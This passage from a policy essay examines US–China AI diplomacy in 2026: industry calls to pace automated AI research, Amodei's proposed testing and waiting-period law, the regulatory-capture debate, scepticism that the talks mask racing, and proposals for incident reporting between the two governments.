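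In the United States, the pressure comes largely from the industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

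In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require the leading labs to accept risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block dangerous training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He has argued that pacing would need cooperation with China, but that China must not become the dominant AI power.

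These aims conflict. Estimates of the American lead range from two to nine months, so a single 90-day wait would use up a third of the lead at the highest estimate and exceed it at the lowest. Because the wait would apply to each big advance, the United States would eventually fall behind unless it got China to wait too.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that keep out competitors. It has some merit, because Anthropic and OpenAI could afford outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer could. But the plan would also restrict Amodei's own company, and a safety rule can be justified even if a company profits from it. Congress could reduce the advantage by funding the tests.

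Trump and the Chinese leadership had both earlier dismissed calls for restraint. Trump called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Beijing and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" to help America. The tone softened around the September summit, but Trump still said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a story carried by ThePrint, that Chinese officials have doubted whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

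### Are the talks cover for racing?

Sceptics can point out that nothing agreed so far requires a lab to delay a model or a government to give up a weapon. Even after announcing the military understanding, Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington's new chip rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators had said that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and would tighten its controls anyway, according to Asia Times (2026). Washington did tighten them. In Washington, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) similarly concluded after the Beijing summit that strategic competition was unchanged.

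Talks could even encourage racing if they made it feel safer. In the worked example of two countries deciding whether to race, both could still pause when a catastrophe meant a loss of 2.5 for each. If a communication channel reduced that loss by a tenth, to 2.25, racing would become the better choice whatever the rival did. This danger is probably small in practice, because a message between officials would do little to limit a catastrophe on that scale. The channel is more useful for preventing a minor accident from turning into a military crisis.

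Defenders of the talks accept that the rivalry will continue. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), an American participant says that unofficial talks with Tsinghua University, now in their seventh year, rest on mutual interest rather than trust. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America expected limited results from the September talks, but told Reuters that sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start.

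Defenders can also cite the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a nuclear hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban treaty. Both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, so their timing doesn't show that the hotline led to the treaty. A modest channel may mean that rivals are ready to agree on more, or it may be all they can agree on.

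How the two governments handle the first serious AI incident will reveal more about their commitment to the arrangement than another summit would. Reporting an accident at one of its own labs, in enough detail for the other side to check, would require a government to give something up, while only complaining about its rival's accidents would not. Before then, the two sides could publish a definition of an incident, name the officials who will respond, and run a joint exercise. None of these steps would require either side to slow its AI development.
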